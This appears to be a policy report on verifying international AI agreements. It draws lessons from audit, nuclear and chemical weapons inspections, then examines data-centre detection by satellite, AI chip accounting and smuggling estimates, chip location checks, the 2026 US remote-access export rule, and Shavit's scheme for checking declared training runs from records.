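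In all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong, the PCAOB found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. These findings are encouraging for the inspection method, because the results would presumably have been better if the host had managed to steer the inspectors towards its best files.

Some of the most sensitive material did leave the inspectors' reach, though. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. New companies have taken another route by hiring auditors outside China. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, PCAOB board member George Botic said that about 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States so far that year and that most used such auditors. He promised to scrutinize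 them closely. Even complete working papers record the auditor's work, so inspectors learn only indirectly what the company did.

The PCAOB still had access in October 2026, when its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai. His trip was the first to the mainland by a head of the agency since the agreement took effect, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time.

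An AI regulator could copy the three conditions almost word for word, but it would have more trouble copying the threat. The Chinese companies listed in New York needed American investors, and their accounts were not normally matters of national defence. A developer that can raise money and find customers at home can refuse inspections, and restricting its sales in Europe may not cost it enough to change its mind.

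### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear verification, and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, complains that they mix up two different kinds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes inside a state, to detect in time whether anyone is diverting material that could go into a bomb. Arms control agreements operate between states, and each party wants to know whether its rival is keeping to agreed limits. The IAEA's work, known as safeguards, is routine and enormous. It comprises about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

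Iraq accepted safeguards in the 1970s as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it access to foreign reactors and fuel. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the declared fuel, and found it in place. Meanwhile, scientists were working on uranium enrichment and a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. An AI verifier who checked only declared training runs could similarly confirm that the records of those runs were accurate and miss an undeclared run in the same facility.

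After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors the right to go wherever they chose. Within months they found enrichment equipment and documents on weapon design. In September, Iraqi soldiers surrounded one team in a car park for four days to try to get the papers back. Even with these powers, the inspectors missed most of the biological weapons programme until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected in 1995.

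Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to places like these. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

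The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. They returned in November 2002 and left again in March 2003, days before the invasion. By then the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The trade-off may not explain everything, since Baghdad also doubted that sanctions would end however well it behaved. Either way, a rule that treats refusal as guilt, which Baker and colleagues consider an advantage of a treaty, would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq after 1996.

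In 1997 the IAEA's board responded to the agency's failure before 1991 by approving the model text of a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare all the buildings on their nuclear sites, as well as related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs, which pick up particles of enriched uranium too small to see. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it.

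North Korea first admitted inspectors in 1992, after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea and agreed to cancel a military exercise. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single operation in 1990, but the chemistry of the samples showed that there had been several operations. American satellite images also showed what looked like two disguised waste stores. When the IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993, North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

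In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for heating oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors watched the idle plant for the next eight years but could not see the uranium enrichment that North Korea was pursuing elsewhere. After the United States confronted it over the enrichment in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006. It let inspectors back into Yongbyon in 2007 during another round of talks and expelled them again in 2009.

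Iran accepted unusually close monitoring in 2015 to get relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency could watch its enrichment plants continuously and track uranium from the mine and centrifuges from the workshop. According to Coe and Vaynman, the deal did not provide for monitoring military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits there could also have given the United States targets to bomb. For suspicious sites that Iran had not declared, the parties agreed on an access procedure that could take 24 days. That is probably fast enough to detect uranium enrichment, which leaves traces for years, but an operator could wipe a computer long before inspectors arrived.

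The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. After that, the IAEA could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had built. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared the country in breach of its obligations, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites soon afterwards.

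The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation, accusing the agency of preparing the way for the attack, and an agreement to resume inspections collapsed within months. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but by the end of 2025 they still could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium.

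### Thirty Americans at a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, an example of verification between rivals, banned the land-based intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers had been deploying in and around Europe. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants.

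The negotiators made more progress after they narrowed their demands. The Soviet Union wanted American missiles out of Western Europe, and by 1986 it had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The new proposal was for inspectors to watch only one missile factory on each side. A sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. It therefore changed its estimate of the risk, even though the secrets in the factory were much the same. New Books Network's page on Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a broader version of this point, that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

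For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans at Votkinsk X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. The X-rays were necessary because the factory also made a permitted intercontinental missile that looked similar in its canister.

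The American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant could not know what happened elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of a type banned by the INF Treaty that Moscow had not declared. Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001, though Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty until 2009. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, 18 years after its inspections ended, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

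### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, provides the inspectors. Governments accepted this because the convention also gives the host ways to protect its secrets during the visit. Inspectors call the procedure managed access, and the Additional Protocol has a version of it too. A chemical challenge inspection would go as follows:

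1. The accusing state names the site and the suspected breach. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
2. The host brings the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary runs, they negotiate, and the team meanwhile monitors the vehicles that leave.
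3. The host explains the site's layout and which areas it considers sensitive, and the team proposes an inspection plan. The host must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it arrived in the country.
4. Inside, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the team to choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, or admit only some of the inspectors to a room. It may also insist that a chemical test report only whether a listed substance is present.
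5. If the host keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the team's concern in another way.
6. The team leaves after at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to an extension. It reports what it found and how far the host cooperated, and the executive council decides whether there was a breach.

Much of this would work in a data centre. An operator could cover its customers' names while inspectors chose racks at random and compared the chips with the declared inventory. But the four-and-a-half-day schedule would be too slow. Chemical residues stay in pipes and soil for much longer than that, whereas an operator can delete a file in seconds. Inspectors at a data centre would therefore need records from before the visit that the operator could not have altered without leaving a trace.

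No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and the end of 2025. A state that requests one has to reveal some of what it knows, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

Syria, which had Russia's protection, fits that description. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Ships had removed the declared stock by mid-2014. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Even then, members relied on special missions and eventually suspended Syria's voting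 rights, but none demanded a challenge inspection. Inspectors got much better access only after the government fell in December 2024.

For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would avoid the diplomatic damage, but states would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual. A false alarm could also send foreign inspectors into a military data centre, and few governments would sign an agreement that allowed that to happen often.

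### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have to combine Panda and McKeon's two kinds of verification. Each government would track its own companies' chips and training runs, much as a safeguards agency tracks nuclear fuel, and would then have to convince the other that its findings were accurate. Both kinds of verification depend on features of nuclear weapons that AI lacks.

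Nuclear safeguards rely on nuclear material being scarce and in only one place at a time, so inspectors can detect a theft by measuring what is left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors cannot detect the theft this way. The same accounting can work for chips, but it only helps before or during training. Daley points out that a regime gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model.

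The INF sensor could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one. AI chips can't be sorted this way, because the same cluster can train a medical model and then a cyberweapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlap between military and civilian uses affects agreements. In Daley's summary, it matters how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are clearly military and separate from ordinary industry. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the treaty that bans biological weapons still has no standing system of inspections. AI lies somewhere in between, because large clusters are easy to spot but a visitor cannot see what they are computing.

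An analysis from an American think tank, NIPP (2026), concludes that comparing AI to arms control is a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general capability that countries compete for through chips, factories, talent and energy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and argues that with enough preparation the verification problems could shrink to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before. NIPP's objection is strong against any attempt to cap what AI can do, but weaker against an agreement to declare large training runs, because inspectors can count chips, which NIPP itself lists among the inputs.

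The lack of parity may be the most serious difference. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other whatever the other did, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might give the leader a lasting advantage. The leader would then have no reason to let a rival see how far ahead it was. But if both sides expect any lead to be short, each may be willing to reveal some of its own progress in exchange for early warning of the other's. Inspection techniques cannot create that shared interest, and the two governments may well disagree about how long a lead would last.

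Staffing such a regime would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that chemical weapons inspectors can still largely use their procedures from 1997, but AI inspectors would have to keep rewriting theirs because AI changes so quickly.

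Somebody also has to employ the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 33 treaties and found that agreements between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral agreements used an international body's inspectors about half the time. A neutral body could, in principle, look at everything and report only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated it, which is hard to promise after the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq.

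Rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Shih and colleagues want American and Chinese researchers to develop AI verification methods that both countries can trust. Daley notes that seismologists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the monitoring system of the later complete test ban, but doubts there is as much time for AI. He suggests short cycles of testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises, to measure both what a method detects and what sensitive information it reveals.

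## Finding data centres and accounting for AI chips

Even inspectors with a right of access have to know which buildings to visit. To find undeclared clusters, a verifier can look for the buildings in satellite images, or it can count the chips that factories have made, subtract those in known locations and try to trace the rest. It makes sense to do both, because a count of factory output would include chips in an ordinary office block that satellite images can't reveal.

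### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its database of large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows alongside. A substation connects the site to the grid. In China a plain rectangular building often hides the substation, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

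Analysts usually find a site by starting from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and rarely by scanning images of a whole country. Epoch AI found one group of Amazon buildings after reading that the company had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that publicly available images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Intelligence services have better satellites and can choose where to point them, but they too save a lot of time if they know which province to search.

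Satellite images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, show cleared ground and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less let an analyst count the fans on a cooling unit. A verifier can check a declaration against such images. On 21 April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 3 April, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

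Infrared images can help show whether a finished data centre is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, but a foreign verifier could not fly drones over a country that refused inspections. Thermal images from satellites are much coarser. Free images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, which is enough to show that a very large building is warm. None of these images shows what the chips inside are computing.

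Public documents provide much of the remaining information, at least in the United States. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators need permits that state the number and power of their generators. Applications to install gas turbines often include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers, and building contractors advertise their projects. In Memphis, the local utility published a picture of the site of xAI's Colossus data centre that marked two substations, one supplying 8 megawatts (MW) and the other planned for 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation about the size of the larger one and inferred another 150 MW of capacity, which matched the utility's later figures.

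A country that does not want an audit is unlikely to publish permits for its data centres. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a site in Nebraska, draws on regulatory filings. Its *Huawei Horinger* entry, on a site in Inner Mongolia, relies instead on company disclosures, satellite images and what Epoch AI knew about the supply of chips. Foreign suppliers of generators and transformers might have useful records, though China makes most of this equipment itself.

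### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have identified the cooling equipment, they can estimate how much power the computers use:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its dimensions and the size and number of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

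Analysts then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the owner installed what it was buying a quarter earlier.

Epoch AI believes that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. It estimates 170 MW for the Horinger site, so the true figure is probably between about 120 and 240 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The model gave 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the error because the building was too small to use that much power. Combining sources also helps. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

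The choice of chip adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, has 81,000 on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. A verifier who measured a site's power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could still misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

### When a site stops standing out

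Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centres below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack the usual signs. At the densities of Horinger and Omaha, a 100 MW site holds between 48,000 and 84,000 H100-equivalents. At the working rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, even 48,000 would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in six days and 10^26 in two months. A site small enough to overlook can therefore train a model above the EU's threshold without splitting the run across several sites.

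This problem will probably get worse because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 100 MW would support nearly 230,000.

Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment gets hotter. Analysts who have measured a site well may still not know who is using its chips, because AI developers rent much of their capacity under secret contracts.

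On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A government could find more, because Epoch AI is a small organisation that concentrates on the largest sites, most of them American. The wide interval is more troubling, because it means that nobody outside the industry knows the total well enough to say how much is missing.

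### The chip ledger

Chip accounting works like a stocktake:

untracked chips = chips made − chips in known installations − chips in transit, in storage or scrapped

The count of AI chips starts at the factory because so few companies can make advanced chips, but it has to be very accurate. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and a verifier lost track of 1 per cent of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at the working rate.

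The real stock is considerably larger. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since then, it would have reached roughly 48 million by early December 2026.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1 per cent of it | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
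|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (round figure) | 100,000 | 69 hours | 29 days |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 200,000 | 35 hours | 14 days |
| 48 million (early December 2026, extrapolated) | 480,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

These times assume that one operator has all the missing chips and can make them work together. Chips scattered among a thousand small buyers are much less worrying. But the allowable percentage of missing chips shrinks as the total stock grows. To keep the number of missing chips below 100,000 today, a verifier would have to account for 99.8 per cent of the total.

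Public figures are far less precise than that. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices, analysts' reports and news coverage. Most of its 90 per cent intervals span about a factor of two. Even if the errors for different chips largely cancelled out and left the total uncertain by only 10 per cent, that would still be ten times the 1 per cent in the example.

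Ordinary delays also produce large gaps between the number of chips sold and the number in operation. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to install. The other 4 million, a fifth of the stock, were presumably in warehouses or unfinished buildings. Chips also wear out, and Epoch AI makes no explicit allowance for this. A verifier would have to account for these losses and see proof that the chips were destroyed, since an owner could report working chips as scrap.

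A government could remove most of the uncertainty about how many chips exist by obtaining the manufacturers' own records, since TSMC knows what it has made and Nvidia knows what it has shipped. It would be harder to find out where the chips are several years later, after they have changed owners several times.

Estimates of China's AI computing capacity depend on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI also counted capacity by owner, leaving out smuggled chips, and found that Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and capacity rented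 from Western cloud companies.

According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague then tried to check this total by estimating how much computing China's AI services need, and got 2.8 million. The result is encouraging because the two had not shared their numbers beforehand, but the colleague admits to a lot of guessing and warns that both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

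### What the record of smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Journalists, prosecutors and researchers have spent years trying to trace the chips that reached China despite the restrictions, and their results are the best available test of how well chips can be accounted for without the buyer's cooperation.

Documents can establish individual cases, but these cover very few chips. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong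 Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, these shipments would contain about 440 chips. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem.

The largest suspected diversions involve companies that bought chips openly. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported a total of $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Kondi reports that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. The stocktake could not show where the other roughly 50,000 chips were, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

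In another case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and these two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of it. If investigators had missed both, the list would total around 30,000.

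Epoch AI estimated unnoticed chip smuggling in two ways. It first adjusted the known cases for false allegations and undetected cases. It then estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sold. This is possible because selling these chips is legal inside China and dealers advertise. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

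The two methods are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The first also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Its median estimate is still about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, which is three times the share in the worked example and would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The documentary evidence from C4ADS accounts for less than a thousandth of that estimate.

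Investigators can also check customs data without the buyer's help. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold difference in a product under export controls deserves an investigation, even though countries sometimes record the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

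Chips were still turning up in late November 2026, when Haslam (2026) reported in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* that racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, had appeared in a Chinese data centre. A sighting like this proves that some chips got through but gives little idea how many.

### Chips made in China

Records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover chips that China designs and makes for itself, but the quantities are modest for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, and would still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply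 in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

A foreign verifier can therefore set a rough upper limit on Chinese production by tracking the supply of memory. This is good evidence against a secret Chinese stockpile as large as America's, but not against a single hidden cluster. Four per cent of every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes is 400,000. The Horinger site has only a fifth of that, but it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if its chips ran as efficiently as the working rate assumes.

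An agreement could give inspectors access to the few Chinese factories that make these chips. American inspectors were once stationed at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant, but chip inspectors would probably have to count chips inside the factory, because chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

### Keeping track after the sale

The simplest way to account for chips is to visit buyers and check that they still have them. American officials do this for some exports, but they need the host government's permission. In October 2022, the Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on a list that makes further exports harder. After another 60 days, it could impose much tighter restrictions. These penalties work only while the buyer wants more American products.

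The United States also puts pressure on countries that chips pass through. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia set up a task force, but a record of arrivals does not show whether a server is still in the country a year later.

Chips could also report their own locations. The usual proposal gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

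maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip in southern Malaysia might reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, which proves that it is within 750 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key to another device. The key therefore needs strong physical protection.

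This location check is cheap and reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. But it works only on chips that have the feature and whose owners allow them to respond. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled or may be broken, so somebody has to follow up. Many chips already in China will never respond, and the Chinese government has objected to tracking features in American chips on security grounds. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 and still pending, would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips and tell the government if they learn that chips have been diverted.

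Nvidia reportedly requires foreign cloud companies to accept monitoring. A seller is well placed to monitor its customers because it services the equipment and can refuse new orders. But it loses money whenever it cuts off a customer, so a government would be unwise to rely on the seller's checks alone.

None of these measures would have caught one case in Malaysia. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew there with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The chips would have passed any location check because they never left Malaysia.

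### The American rule on remote access

When the engineers made their trip, Chinese customers could generally rent American chips in other countries. A new US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is intended to prevent large-scale use of this kind. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, attributes the rule largely to the Megaspeed scandal.

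Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

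That limit is strict, since 760 chips running at the working rate would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule also adds together the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as one. It covers later changes of use, so a cloud company that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, except for qualifying American companies.

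The rule's most useful effect for an auditor may be the records it produces. Cloud companies have a strong reason to find out who their customers are and who owns them, and the American government should learn from licence applications which Chinese companies use which data centres. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a chain of holding companies can make a Chinese parent hard to identify. Megaspeed's ownership was still unclear after years of billion-dollar purchases. A customer could also rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites, though it would then have trouble using them for a single training run.

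The rule may also make some training harder to observe. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves contracts, bills and network records with a company that the United States can threaten to cut off. If the developer moves the work to smuggled or Huawei chips in China, American officials have no such company to ask for records.

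## Checking a declared training run from its records

A verifier that has found a data centre and counted its chips still does not know what they computed. Suppose a developer declares that a cluster trained a particular model on particular data between March and June. If the developer had to keep records during training, the verifier can test this claim by repeating small, randomly chosen parts of the run. A government that instead repeated every developer's whole run would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Checking from records requires a lot of help from the developer, so it is possible only under agreed access or where a regulator makes such records a condition of sale.

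### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme on which most later proposals build. A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights and keeps updating it. That piece depends on all the data and settings used up to that moment, which makes it a kind of fingerprint of the run. The scheme works as follows:

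1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly stops work and copies the weights in memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip also computes a hash of it, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the original changes, and keeps the hash where the developer cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training record, consisting of the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. At first the verifier receives only hashes of these.
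3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the training record that led to them.
5. The verifier picks some segments, the stretches between two checkpoints. It loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
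6. If the record holds up, the verifier uses it to check the amount of computation, the data and the settings against the rules.

The hashes stop an operator from quietly rewriting its files before inspectors arrive, because a changed file would no longer match its hash.

Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose the limit is about 10^25 FLOP, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days. An owner of 100,000 H100s would then face 771 chip inspections a year, and an owner of 10 million would face about 77,000. The number grows in proportion to the stock, so it would be roughly 370,000 for the extrapolated 48 million H100-equivalents of early December 2026. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so 370 inspectors would be enough, compared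 with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the 90 per cent chance applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 operations does not prove that the developer went on to exceed the limit.

### Forged records

Shavit's idea of repeating segments of training comes from proof of learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers soon broke that method by creating false records that passed its tests. An auditor's job is even harder, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training.

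*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) closed some of these gaps. Its method computes a random seed from the dataset and uses it to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily start from a finished model and work backwards to an innocent-looking dataset.

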